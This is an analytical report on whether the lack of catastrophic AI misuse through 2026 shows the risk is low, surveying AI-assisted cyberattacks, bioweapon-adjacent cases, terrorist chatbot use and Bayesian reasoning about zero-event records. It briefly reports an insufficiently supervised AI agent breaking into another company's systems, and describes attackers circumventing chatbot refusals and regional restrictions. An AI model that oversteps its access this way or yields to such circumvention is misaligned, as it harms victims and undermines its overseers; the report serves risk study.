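# Does the Absence of Catastrophic AI Misuse Show That the Risk Is Low?

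## The argument and its premises

Since at least 2023, AI developers and researchers have warned that people could use AI systems to make biological weapons or cripple the computer networks a country depends on. As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet done either on a catastrophic scale. Some commentators infer that the risk is low, or that those who warned of it exaggerated. This inference is the clean-record argument, where a clean record means a period in which no such catastrophe has come to light, even if smaller misuse has occurred.

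Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave an early and clear version of the argument in *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), a commentary for Fortune magazine. Casado recalled that many people had thought GPT-2, a language model OpenAI built in 2019, too dangerous to release, but companies had since run far more powerful models for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others had feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado had not seen one meaningful example. Casado concluded that lawmakers should keep to the rules that already govern computer systems until research has established AI's marginal risk, meaning a new class of risk that those rules cannot handle.

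By 2026 the argument had moved to computer security. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public, and some commentators said that a leak would be a disaster. Then came GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) looked back at what he had written a few weeks earlier. He had said that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold of capability as Mythos, but that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. The people predicting unprecedented damage, he had written, were "set up to be wrong". A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures had since made him nervous about this verdict, though he largely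 stood by it. A month later, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that AI had been an essential tool in computer security for a little over six months, that nothing very bad had happened, and that the world was probably "almost out of the woods".

### What counts as catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or a cyber disaster of national scale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites the legal threshold shared by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which trethe a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The damage threshold is fairly easy to meet. In late October 2026, hackers were suspected of stealing billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. If AI had materially helped them, the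 theft would meet the legal threshold while falling well short of a national disaster. Whether the record counts as free of catastrophic misuse therefore depends partly on the definition used.

A threat actor is a person, group or state that attempts an attack. Uplift is how much more harm such an actor can do with AI than with other available resources, such as a search engine, a textbook or a skilled accomplice. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts found in any library gains almost no uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same idea in its risk models, which separate the harm expected without AI from the harm that AI adds.

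Misuse is only one way for AI to do great damage. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls loss of control misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and treats accidents separately. In the most prominent AI incident of 2026, an OpenAI agent that its staff were not supervising closely enough broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face, so the breach was not misuse and does not count for or against a clean record on catastrophic misuse.

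A well-known post by David Sacks makes an argument that sounds similar but is different. In August 2025 Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The full text, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, shows that he meant narratives in which one leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and becomes a godlike superintelligence. He countered that leading models were clustering around similar scores and that five large American companies were competing. He did not discuss terrorists or weapons. The competition he described may even increase the risk of misuse, since many strong models from many suppliers are harder to keep away from threat actors than one. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) likewise provides evidence about superintelligence rather than misuse. It reviews the record of 2023 to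 2025 and finds no sustained self-improvement and no intractable lethal misalignment.

### Four premises

Proponents rarely write the argument out in full. Written out, it needs something like the following.

1. No catastrophic misuse has happened.
2. If the risk were as high as claimed, catastrophic misuse would probably have happened by now.
3. If it had happened, we would know.
4. The conditions behind the record will continue.

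Therefore the risk of catastrophic misuse is low.

We can observe only that no catastrophic misuse has become public. Inferring premise 1, that none has happened, requires premise 3. Premise 2 makes the absence evidence against a high risk in the past, and premise 4 is needed to extend that conclusion beyond the past.

Premise 1 looks safe, but it is narrower than Casado's 2024 claim that AI had barely changed the threat landscape. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a large and fast-growing number of criminal misuse incidents, with strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. For catastrophic risks, it finds little real-world exposure, and the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. Anyone making the argument now has to limit it to catastrophes and explain why the smaller incidents are not early signs of larger ones.

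The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and whether that premise is true depends on what exactly somebody claimed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about AI systems with capabilities that could cause mass harm, whether through malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. The mean estimate was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments took no further AI-specific measures. Spread evenly over six years, that is about 4% a year. An expert who believed the figure would still have put the chance of no catastrophe in 2025 and 2026 at roughly 92%, and the chance of none due to misuse higher still. For a claim of that size, premise 2 is false so far. It would be true for a claim that a disaster was nearly certain within months.

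Premise 3 assumes that we would know about both the deaths and AI's part in them. Thousands of deaths would be hard to hide, but AI's part might not be, especially if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, where no developer keeps a log.

In premise 4, "conditions" has to include how capable the available models are, who can get them, what safeguards developers and defenders maintain, and what attackers want. Models have changed a great deal since Casado wrote. If safeguards are part of the reason catastrophic misuse has not occurred, the record is not evidence that removing them would be safe.

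### Three strengths of conclusion

"The risk is low" can mean several things, and people who accept one of them often write as if they had established another.

The weakest version of the argument is that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far lowers the estimated risk somewhat. Its only premise is that such a record is more probable if the risk is low than if it is high, which is nearly always true. People who worry about misuse should accept this version, but how much the record lowers the estimate remains an open question.

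A bolder reading is that the record refutes particular forecasts. This requires a forecast definite enough to fail. Casado's election example qualifies if anyone did predict that deepfakes would decide the result, because the election is over. The Mythos case is less clear. Lambert looked up what people had said, and one of his examples is the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April 2026 that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. That is a conditional forecast with no deadline. GLM-5.3 arguably met the condition, but a month or two is a short time for someone to plan and cause a disaster. When a forecast does fail, the failure is evidence against that forecaster's view of the world, but it doesn't refute more cautious forecasts.

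On the strongest reading, the record shows that the risk is negligible. This requires a demanding version of every premise. The record must be long enough that even a small yearly risk would probably have produced a catastrophe by now, and premise 4 must hold while the technology keeps changing. It seems doubtful that a few years could support this conclusion alone, and writers who come close to it usually rely on other reasons. Gyges adds that more people and money go into fixing security flaws than into exploiting them, and that essential equipment is mostly not on the internet. Michael Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* (2026), hardly uses the record. Frank thinks the real limits on biological and chemical misuse are hands-on expertise, laboratories, materials, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and detection. Reasons like these do not depend on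 the record, so they would be as strong the day after a model's release as five years later.

### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the fullest version of the opposing argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He starts from the premise that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that so far the same person has seldom had both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline. A capable AI system could give an average person the ability by guiding them through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair. Amodei suspects that many people have the motive, and that if they get an easy way to kill millions,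 "sooner or later one of them will do it".

A clean record is weak evidence against this worry for two reasons. Amodei does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, and says he would bet against it. The danger he describes comes from small chances adding up over millions of people and a few years. More importantly, the worry is that premise 4 is false. If attacks have been rare because few people had both the skill and the motive, the record from those years is a poor guide to a time when more people have both.

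How much AI had helped would-be attackers by 2025 is disputed. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from early 2026, describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site with less alarming results. The trial set 153 novices five laboratory tasks, giving some a mid-2025 model to help them and others only the internet. Only 5 to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. This is reassuring about the models of that time. But if they gave novices no real uplift, the lack of attacks up to 2025 is no test of what Amodei fears. A sceptic who holds that past models were useless to attackers cannot very well argue that the absence of attacks with them shows future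 models to be safe.

### The best case for the argument

A better defence of the argument begins with older predictions of catastrophe. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists a century of confident predictions of doom, including Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mathew Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, reports a smaller case that Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, raised when Anthropic announced Mythos. In 1995 people compared the release of SATAN, a tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks, to mailing automatic rifles to random addresses, but the harm they feared did not occur. The case closest to the present subject comes from a Combating Terrorism Center article on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, which reports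 that terrorists produced only fairly crude weapons in the two decades after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, despite all the alarm.

These histories give a reason to discount new warnings before looking at AI. But they are a selective sample, because lists compiled to mock failed warnings leave out the ones that came true. For example, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's article, the CIA told senior officials in the spring and summer of 2001 that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. Ingram makes the same point with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf does arrive.

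The defence is stronger if it can also explain why the record is clean, because an explanation would support premise 4. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that germs are bad weapons for almost any purpose, since an attacker can neither time nor aim them, and a bomb or a gun is cheaper and more predictable. Transformer adds that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, and hardly any of the recipients attack anyone. If few people want to use such weapons, then giving more people the skill to do so raises the risk less than Amodei fears. He calls this gap between what is possible and what bad actors choose to do the best objection to his view. He replies that motives can change and that even a very rare one "only has to materialize once". That is a fair point, but it shows only that an attack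 is possible, not how probable it is.

Another objection is that the warnings can't be tested. Mueller observes that some people give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, and that if this doesn't happen, they can say they were 90% right. He is writing about extinction, but the objection also applies to warnings about misuse. If no record could ever count against a warning, it is not an empirical claim, and nobody should have to base policy on it.

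This complaint is fair to make about some warnings. A warning that disaster will come "sooner or later" has no date, so no quiet year can disprove it. But the complaint goes too far when applied to a forecast that gives a probability and a date. One quiet decade cannot refute a 10% forecast, but it should lower confidence in it a little, and a run of such forecasts can fail badly. If someone gave each of 50 unrelated disasters a 10% chance and those figures were correct, the chance that none would occur would be about half of one percent. Mueller's own examples do not form such a run, because they come from different people and several were predictions of near-certain disaster.

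Some of those who warn of AI misuse have tried to meet the demand. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI may occur. These can be proved wrong only if an attack happens, so they leave Mueller's complaint about the quiet years mostly unanswered. The expert survey's figure of 21.5% by 2030 comes closer to what he asks for. The demand also applies to sceptics, who seldom say what short of a catastrophe would change their minds. Lambert is a partial exception. He named the prediction he thought would fail and said what he saw as the evidence, and when the vulnerability disclosures accumulated, he asked in public whether he had been wrong.

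## What the record of AI misuse contains

As of 5 December 2026, no publicly known event meets the definition of catastrophic misuse. Premise 1 therefore holds in its narrow form, at least for publicly known events.

The support for this zero is indirect, because it comes from the writing of people who watch for such an event. In October, Casper and colleagues at the Belfer Center treated the first major terrorist attack with AI as still to come. In September, Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argued for a layered defence before AI-enabled bioweapons become "demonstrably effective", which implies that they were not yet effective in that sense. On 5 December itself, the FBI warned that hackers were using autonomous AI tools against governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous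 AI to Attack Government* (2026), the tools automate a break-in from the first scan to the theft of data, though people still direct them. These attacks are serious, but the FBI would presumably have led with a national disaster if it had known of one.

The definition could, if read literally, also cover an army that uses AI to choose targets in a war. But the clean-record argument is usually about criminals, terrorists and covert state attacks. Whether wartime targeting belongs with them is a separate dispute.

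The record contains a great deal of AI misuse that fell short of catastrophe. It has the most evidence on cyberattacks and the least on biology. It also includes terrorist attacks that killed people, but it is mostly unclear how much the AI mattered.

### Cyberattacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, compiled from published reports. It had 289 entries for January 2023 to 17 November 2026. Five date from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026.

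The compilers grade each entry by the strength of its evidence. They call 146 entries confirmed because the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that the attackers used AI and had evidence such as logs or recovered prompts. They call another 110 strong because a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are only suspected, because the evidence is thin, second-hand or drawn from the attacker's own boasts.

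The compilers warn that they are counting published reports, so the record leaves out attacks that nobody wrote up or in which nobody spotted the AI. Only 57 of the 289 entries rest on reports from two or more independent publishers. Reported attacks more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, but security firms may also have started looking harder for AI in the cases they investigate. The rise is probably real, but it's hard to say how large it is.

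The entries also vary widely in seriousness. Many of the early ones are frauds, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or a deepfaked video call in Hong Kong, and some are failed attempts. The AI's role has changed since then. In all 27 cases from 2024 it only assisted a human, but it carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of 80 cases in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. This shift is more informative than the total number of cases, because a general surge of interest in AI would have increased both kinds, though reporters may well prefer to cover the autonomous ones.

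In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a largely automated espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. One reason is that anyone can now download an agent framework, which is attack software that takes a goal from its operator, splits it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and picks the next move.

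Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which had real victims. A group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. It also used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of ties to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. At an energy company, they claimed they could remotely control the charging current of home electric-car chargers, but Anthropic does not report that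 they did so.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample of misuse. The company also sees only its own customers. Still, the attackers in the cyber cases did all this without Anthropic's most capable models.

Attacks on infrastructure are the most relevant to the risk of a cyber disaster, because someone who controls a pump or a switch can do physical damage, unlike someone who steals records. In August 2026 a US advisory warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers, the small computers that run such equipment. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes an "active threat" to the energy, water and agricultural industries. A few days later Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported on a wave of attacks on utilities. However, a warning about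 attacks in progress does not establish how much damage they did, and nothing on a national scale followed.

In late November Florian Schütz, director of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those got in, but The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) mentions no major disruption.

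All five reports arrived within days of each other, from victims who came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that had repelled an attack might not have bothered to report it, so the 80% success rate among them is not a reliable estimate for attacks in general. Two days before Schütz spoke, his agency had said that the agents got in every time, and it has not explained the difference. The absence of disruption is also hard to interpret without knowing who the attackers were. They may have wanted only data, lacked the skill to interfere with the equipment, or been keeping their access for later.

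Other governments describe the same pattern but give fewer figures. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in early December that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agent frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News notes that the agency gave no count and did not separate attempts from break-ins. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. British authorities have seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and some incidents temporarily took internet-facing services offline, according to The Hacker News.

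Security companies have supplied some of the missing detail. CrowdStrike traced an October campaign to Vapor Panda, a group based in China that targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them. Microsoft described another China-aligned group whose agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Both groups used ARTEX, a free tool for testing network defences that attackers had adopted within weeks of its release in July.

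By the end of 2026, attackers using AI had repeatedly broken into the kinds of organisation where a cyber disaster could begin. As far as is publicly known, they stole data, extorted money, caused brief outages and left themselves ways back in.

### Biology and weapons

There was almost no public record of AI misuse involving biology before September 2026. Anthropic believes that until then no private company had published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

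Anthropic then described five cases. In the first, a reseller gave virologists at civilian and military institutions covert access to Claude, Anthropic's model. One of them wanted help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In the second, a researcher used Claude for weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, a customer of another reseller had Claude draft a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The last two cases concern toxins. One researcher was looking for new painkillers among animal venoms, and the other was redesigning several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

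None of this is an attack, and it isn't clear that anyone was attempting one. The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic says explicitly that it does not assert they intended harm. Their research is dual-use, so the same results could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic was suspicious largely because of the secrecy. The users had got round its regional restrictions, and some had connections to military or state programmes. But a scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service also has an innocent reason to hide.

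The help Claude gave also varied. Anthropic estimates that in the bird flu case it was mostly clerical, because the company's filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models. Drafting a whole research proposal in an hour is more impressive, but a proposal is still far from being a weapon. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

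This is weak evidence of danger, but it does refute the version of the clean-record argument that says nobody with access to dangerous pathogens has shown any interest in using AI. There is still no public evidence that anyone has made a biological weapon with AI.

The intent is much plainer in the cases involving conventional weapons. Anthropic describes six, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to design weapons or write software for them, and in the other two they used it for procurement or gathering intelligence. One Chinese user built a program for choosing which air defences to suppress first, and midway through the project changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A small Russian team, apparently freelancers, worked on a swarm of attack drones that could select a person as a target and detonate without a human decision. They tested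 the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards.

The Yemeni group got furthest towards a physical result. It was working on guided rockets and longer-range missiles, using several copies of Claude in place of software engineers. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But according to Anthropic, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so banning its accounts will not have ended the programme.

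These cases count as deliberate attempts to make weapons with AI. But a working rocket or drone swarm would not by itself be catastrophic misuse, since armed groups and armies already kill people with such weapons.

### Terrorism

The record includes people killed and wounded by attackers who had consulted a chatbot. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* on 28 October 2026. Its researchers had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported.

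The way the twelve cases were selected limits the conclusions they support. The researchers left out propaganda, which is probably the most common terrorist use of AI, and concentrated on attack preparation. They could include a plot only if AI's part in it had become known, which usually requires an arrest, a seized phone or a trial. The cases therefore probably over-represent plotters who were caught and people careless enough to discuss an attack with a commercial chatbot. The study opens with a recent example, a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI.

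AI's contribution to such plots seems fairly mundane. Broekaert and Webber (2025) kept a database of that year's cases, and their *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* reports that people used AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to make pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to refine their tactics in conversation. They mostly used free products. Broekaert and Webber see this as a continuation of how lone attackers had long used forums and messaging apps, except that a chatbot answers a person's specific question and then any follow-ups.

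Some of these plots ended in violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025. The perpetrator had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading the police. In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three girls at school after months of working on a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, the family of a wounded child sued OpenAI, making the still unproven claim that ChatGPT played a part in it. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025.

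The finding about New Delhi comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that also tracks such cases. In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026), the group counted more than 30 public cases in which AI had served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, and linked them to more than 70 deaths. These people died in attacks whose perpetrators had used AI, but the link leaves open whether any of them would have lived if the chatbot had refused to answer.

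Most of these attackers worked alone or in small cells. The best evidence on an organised group comes from northeast Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said both main factions had set up special AI units with laptops and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had no access, so they sent their questions up to the units, which sent back answers. Foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach commanders how to phrase requests and get round refusals.

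The former members believed it worked. One said AI had told them which chemicals would make their bombs more powerful. Another recalled sending 200 fighters into an attack and losing 60, and said AI had taught the group that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Some of the advice was bad. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen died in training, and eight made the jump.

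Juelich's interviewees have left the group, and they may exaggerate or misremember. She did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack the group could not have carried out otherwise. Some interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, but its use of AI has remained conventional. Her findings do undermine another argument that the risk is low, which is that terrorists are too slow or disorganised to take up AI.

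### How the count depends on the threshold

A reasonable count of the times people have used AI to do serious harm can be anywhere from zero to several hundred, depending on what is included.

| What counts | Record at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mass casualties or a national cyber disaster caused with AI | None known |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, with material help from AI | None established, but the suspected Binance theft is a candidate |
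| Deaths in attacks whose perpetrators used AI as an assistant | More than 70, across more than 30 cases, according to Tech Against Terrorism in July |
| Break-ins by AI agents at infrastructure operators | Two confirmed in Switzerland, with no figure for the United States |
| Reported cyberattacks with stated or suspected use of AI | 289 up to 17 November, according to *AI Hacking Incidents* |

People on both sides can pick the row that suits them, and ambiguous terms make this easier. ASIS International writes that chatbots have already facilitated "mass casualty events", and its examples include the Finnish attack, which wounded three people. By that usage, the record is not clean. The attacks are real, but a reader who has just heard about engineered pandemics will take the phrase to mean something much larger.

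The OECD AI incident monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) applies a similarly low threshold. Its machine-written explanation classes terrorists' use of chatbots as an incident with realised harm, and calls the AI's role "pivotal" because it provided information that facilitated attacks. Search engines and street maps would also be pivotal in many attacks by that standard.

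The count of zero AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks is probably least secure in northeast Nigeria. Boko Haram's factions have killed more than 50 people in a single attack on several occasions, and their former members say that AI made their bombs stronger. If AI's advice materially helped in one attack of that size, the attack would have met the legal threshold for deaths without appearing in anyone's count. This is only a possibility, because the findings that HSToday lists do not link AI to the deaths in any particular attack. But someone who sets the bar for mass casualties at 50 deaths should be less sure that the true number is zero than someone who sets it in the thousands.

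### Attempts, harms and what AI added

Many of the cases above are only attempts. The Yemeni rocket apparently failed, the police arrested the Montreal teenager before any attack, and Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than one in twenty of the organisations it targeted. Attempts show that people want to do harm with AI and will put work into it. They are weak evidence of whether AI helps those people succeed, and even weaker evidence of what stopped the ones who failed.

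Other cases involved undoubted harm: identity records were stolen, companies were extorted, and people were wounded in Finland and killed in New Delhi. Evidence that the harm would not have happened without AI is nearly always missing. Terrorists built bombs and teenagers attacked schools long before chatbots existed. To show that AI made the difference, an investigator would need to know what the attacker could have found or done without it, and police files and news reports rarely cover that.

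Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 AI models, and judged that around a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily turn up. This makes it plausible that AI contributed something in at least some of the real cases. But the group judged only the text of the responses, and a successful attack takes much more than useful text. Boko Haram's bomb-makers provide stronger evidence because they describe what happened when they followed the advice, though they were also gaining experience and might have improved anyway.

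The case that AI has made a real difference is strongest in cybercrime. Anthropic's investigators say that a politically motivated hacker, several unconnected criminals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Their assessment lacks a comparison group, and the company has an interest in showing both that its models are powerful and that it catches people who abuse them. CISA, which sells no models, is more restrained, saying that the frameworks let attackers exploit the same weaknesses faster and at more organisations at once, but do not change their techniques.

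AI can cause a lot of additional harm even if it only lets criminals work faster. Suppose a gang able to rob 20 companies a year by hand now robs 200 with AI agents. Without AI, 180 of those thefts would not have happened, yet an investigator examining any one of them could truthfully report that the gang had the skill to commit it by hand.

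## How much a run of zero events can prove

There have been no publicly known AI catastrophes, and the clean-record argument rests entirely on that fact. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of an operation in which no patient has died yet, as do aircraft engineers when they estimate the risk of a flight computer that has never failed. The mathematics they use is fairly simple and applies to AI misuse with little change.

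### When absence is evidence

The law of likelihood holds that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. People who worry about misuse often answer the argument with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but the slogan is wrong by this standard, as the philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). His main example is a fossil midway in form between two living species. If finding one would be evidence that the species share an ancestor, then searching and not finding one must be evidence that they don't. That evidence may be very weak, because fossils seldom form and the search will probably fail whether or not they share an ancestor.

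Econlib, an economics website, quotes a short proof of the same point by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk. A person's present confidence in a claim is the average of the confidence they would have after seeing an event and the confidence they would have after not seeing it, each weighted by its probability. An average lies between the values that go into it. So someone who would become more confident that the risk is high after an AI-enabled attack next year must, to be consistent, become at least slightly less confident after a year without one.

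The slogan does hold when our method could not have detected what we were looking for. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who trawls the sea with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. The catch would look the same whether the sea held millions of smaller fish or none, so it is no evidence about them. Likewise, a clean record would be no evidence of low risk if nobody could recognise an AI-enabled catastrophe when it happened. The argument therefore needs its third premise, that we would know if a catastrophe had happened.

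The absence of an event is evidence against a hypothesis exactly when the event was more likely under that hypothesis than under its rival. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the probability of the observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is not evidence for either hypothesis over the other, as with Eddington's net.

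Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before an observation by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 ends at odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% confidence.

### Two cases over three clean years

If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

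Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse is either 30% or 1%, and considers the two equally likely. If it is 30%, the probability of three years without a catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If it is 1%, the probability is about 97%. That is roughly 2.8 times as high, so three such years are enough to lower belief in the 30% figure from 50% to about 26%. After six more, the evidence would favor the 1% figure by more than 20 to 1.

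Suppose instead that the choice is between annual probabilities of 1.0% and 0.15%, which are more like the figures people discuss when they start from how rare such attacks were before AI. Three clean years have a probability of 97.0% under the higher figure and 99.6% under the lower, so belief in the higher figure falls from 50% to about 49.4%. It would take about 350 clean years for the evidence to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1. The choice still matters because the higher figure means nearly seven times as many catastrophes in the long run.

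| Clean years | Belief in 30% a year, against 1% | Belief in 1.0% a year, against 0.15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 26% | 49.4% |
| 10 | 3% | 48% |
| 50 | below 0.0001% | 39% |
| 350 | effectively zero | 5% |

A single catastrophe would have a much larger effect than the quiet years. If at least one had occurred during the three years, belief in 1.0% over 0.15% would have risen from 50% to about 87%. This difference follows from Yudkowsky's average, though it may seem unfair to sceptics, whose evidence builds up slowly while their opponents' could arrive in a day. An event was improbable under both estimates, so its absence does little to distinguish them, but its occurrence would be strong evidence for the higher one.

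Proposing an even lower figure doesn't help the sceptic. If catastrophic misuse were impossible, the probability of three years without it would be 100%. If the yearly risk were 1%, the probability would still be 97%. So the likelihood ratio favouring any rival hypothesis over a 1% yearly risk can't exceed about 1.03.

We can put numbers on premise 2, that a high risk would probably have produced a catastrophe by now. If someone said in 2023 that a catastrophe by the end of 2026 was 95% certain, the absence of one favors a forecast of no catastrophe over theirs by 20 to 1. Two years without a catastrophe count only slightly against the expert survey's estimate of 21.5% by 2030. Someone who began by giving equal probability to that estimate and to no risk at all would have lowered their confidence in the estimate from 50% to about 48%.

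People who start with different odds will also reach different conclusions from the same record. Suppose two people are weighing whether the chance of a catastrophe is 30% a year or 1%. One begins 90% sure of the higher figure and the other 10% sure. After three years without one, correct updating leaves them about 76% and 4% sure, so they still disagree strongly.

All these figures assume that the yearly chance stays constant. If it is rising, early clean years are weaker evidence about the chance today.

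### The rule of three

Bayes' rule requires someone to name the rival hypotheses and give them starting odds. Doctors often just want to know how high the risk could still be, given that nothing has gone wrong so far.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand examined what a run of zero events can prove in their 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A long-used contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The question is whether the new agent is safer.

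The upper 95% bound is the highest risk that would still give a clean run of this length 5% of the time. For n patients who each face a risk of p, it is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound after zero events in n trials is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

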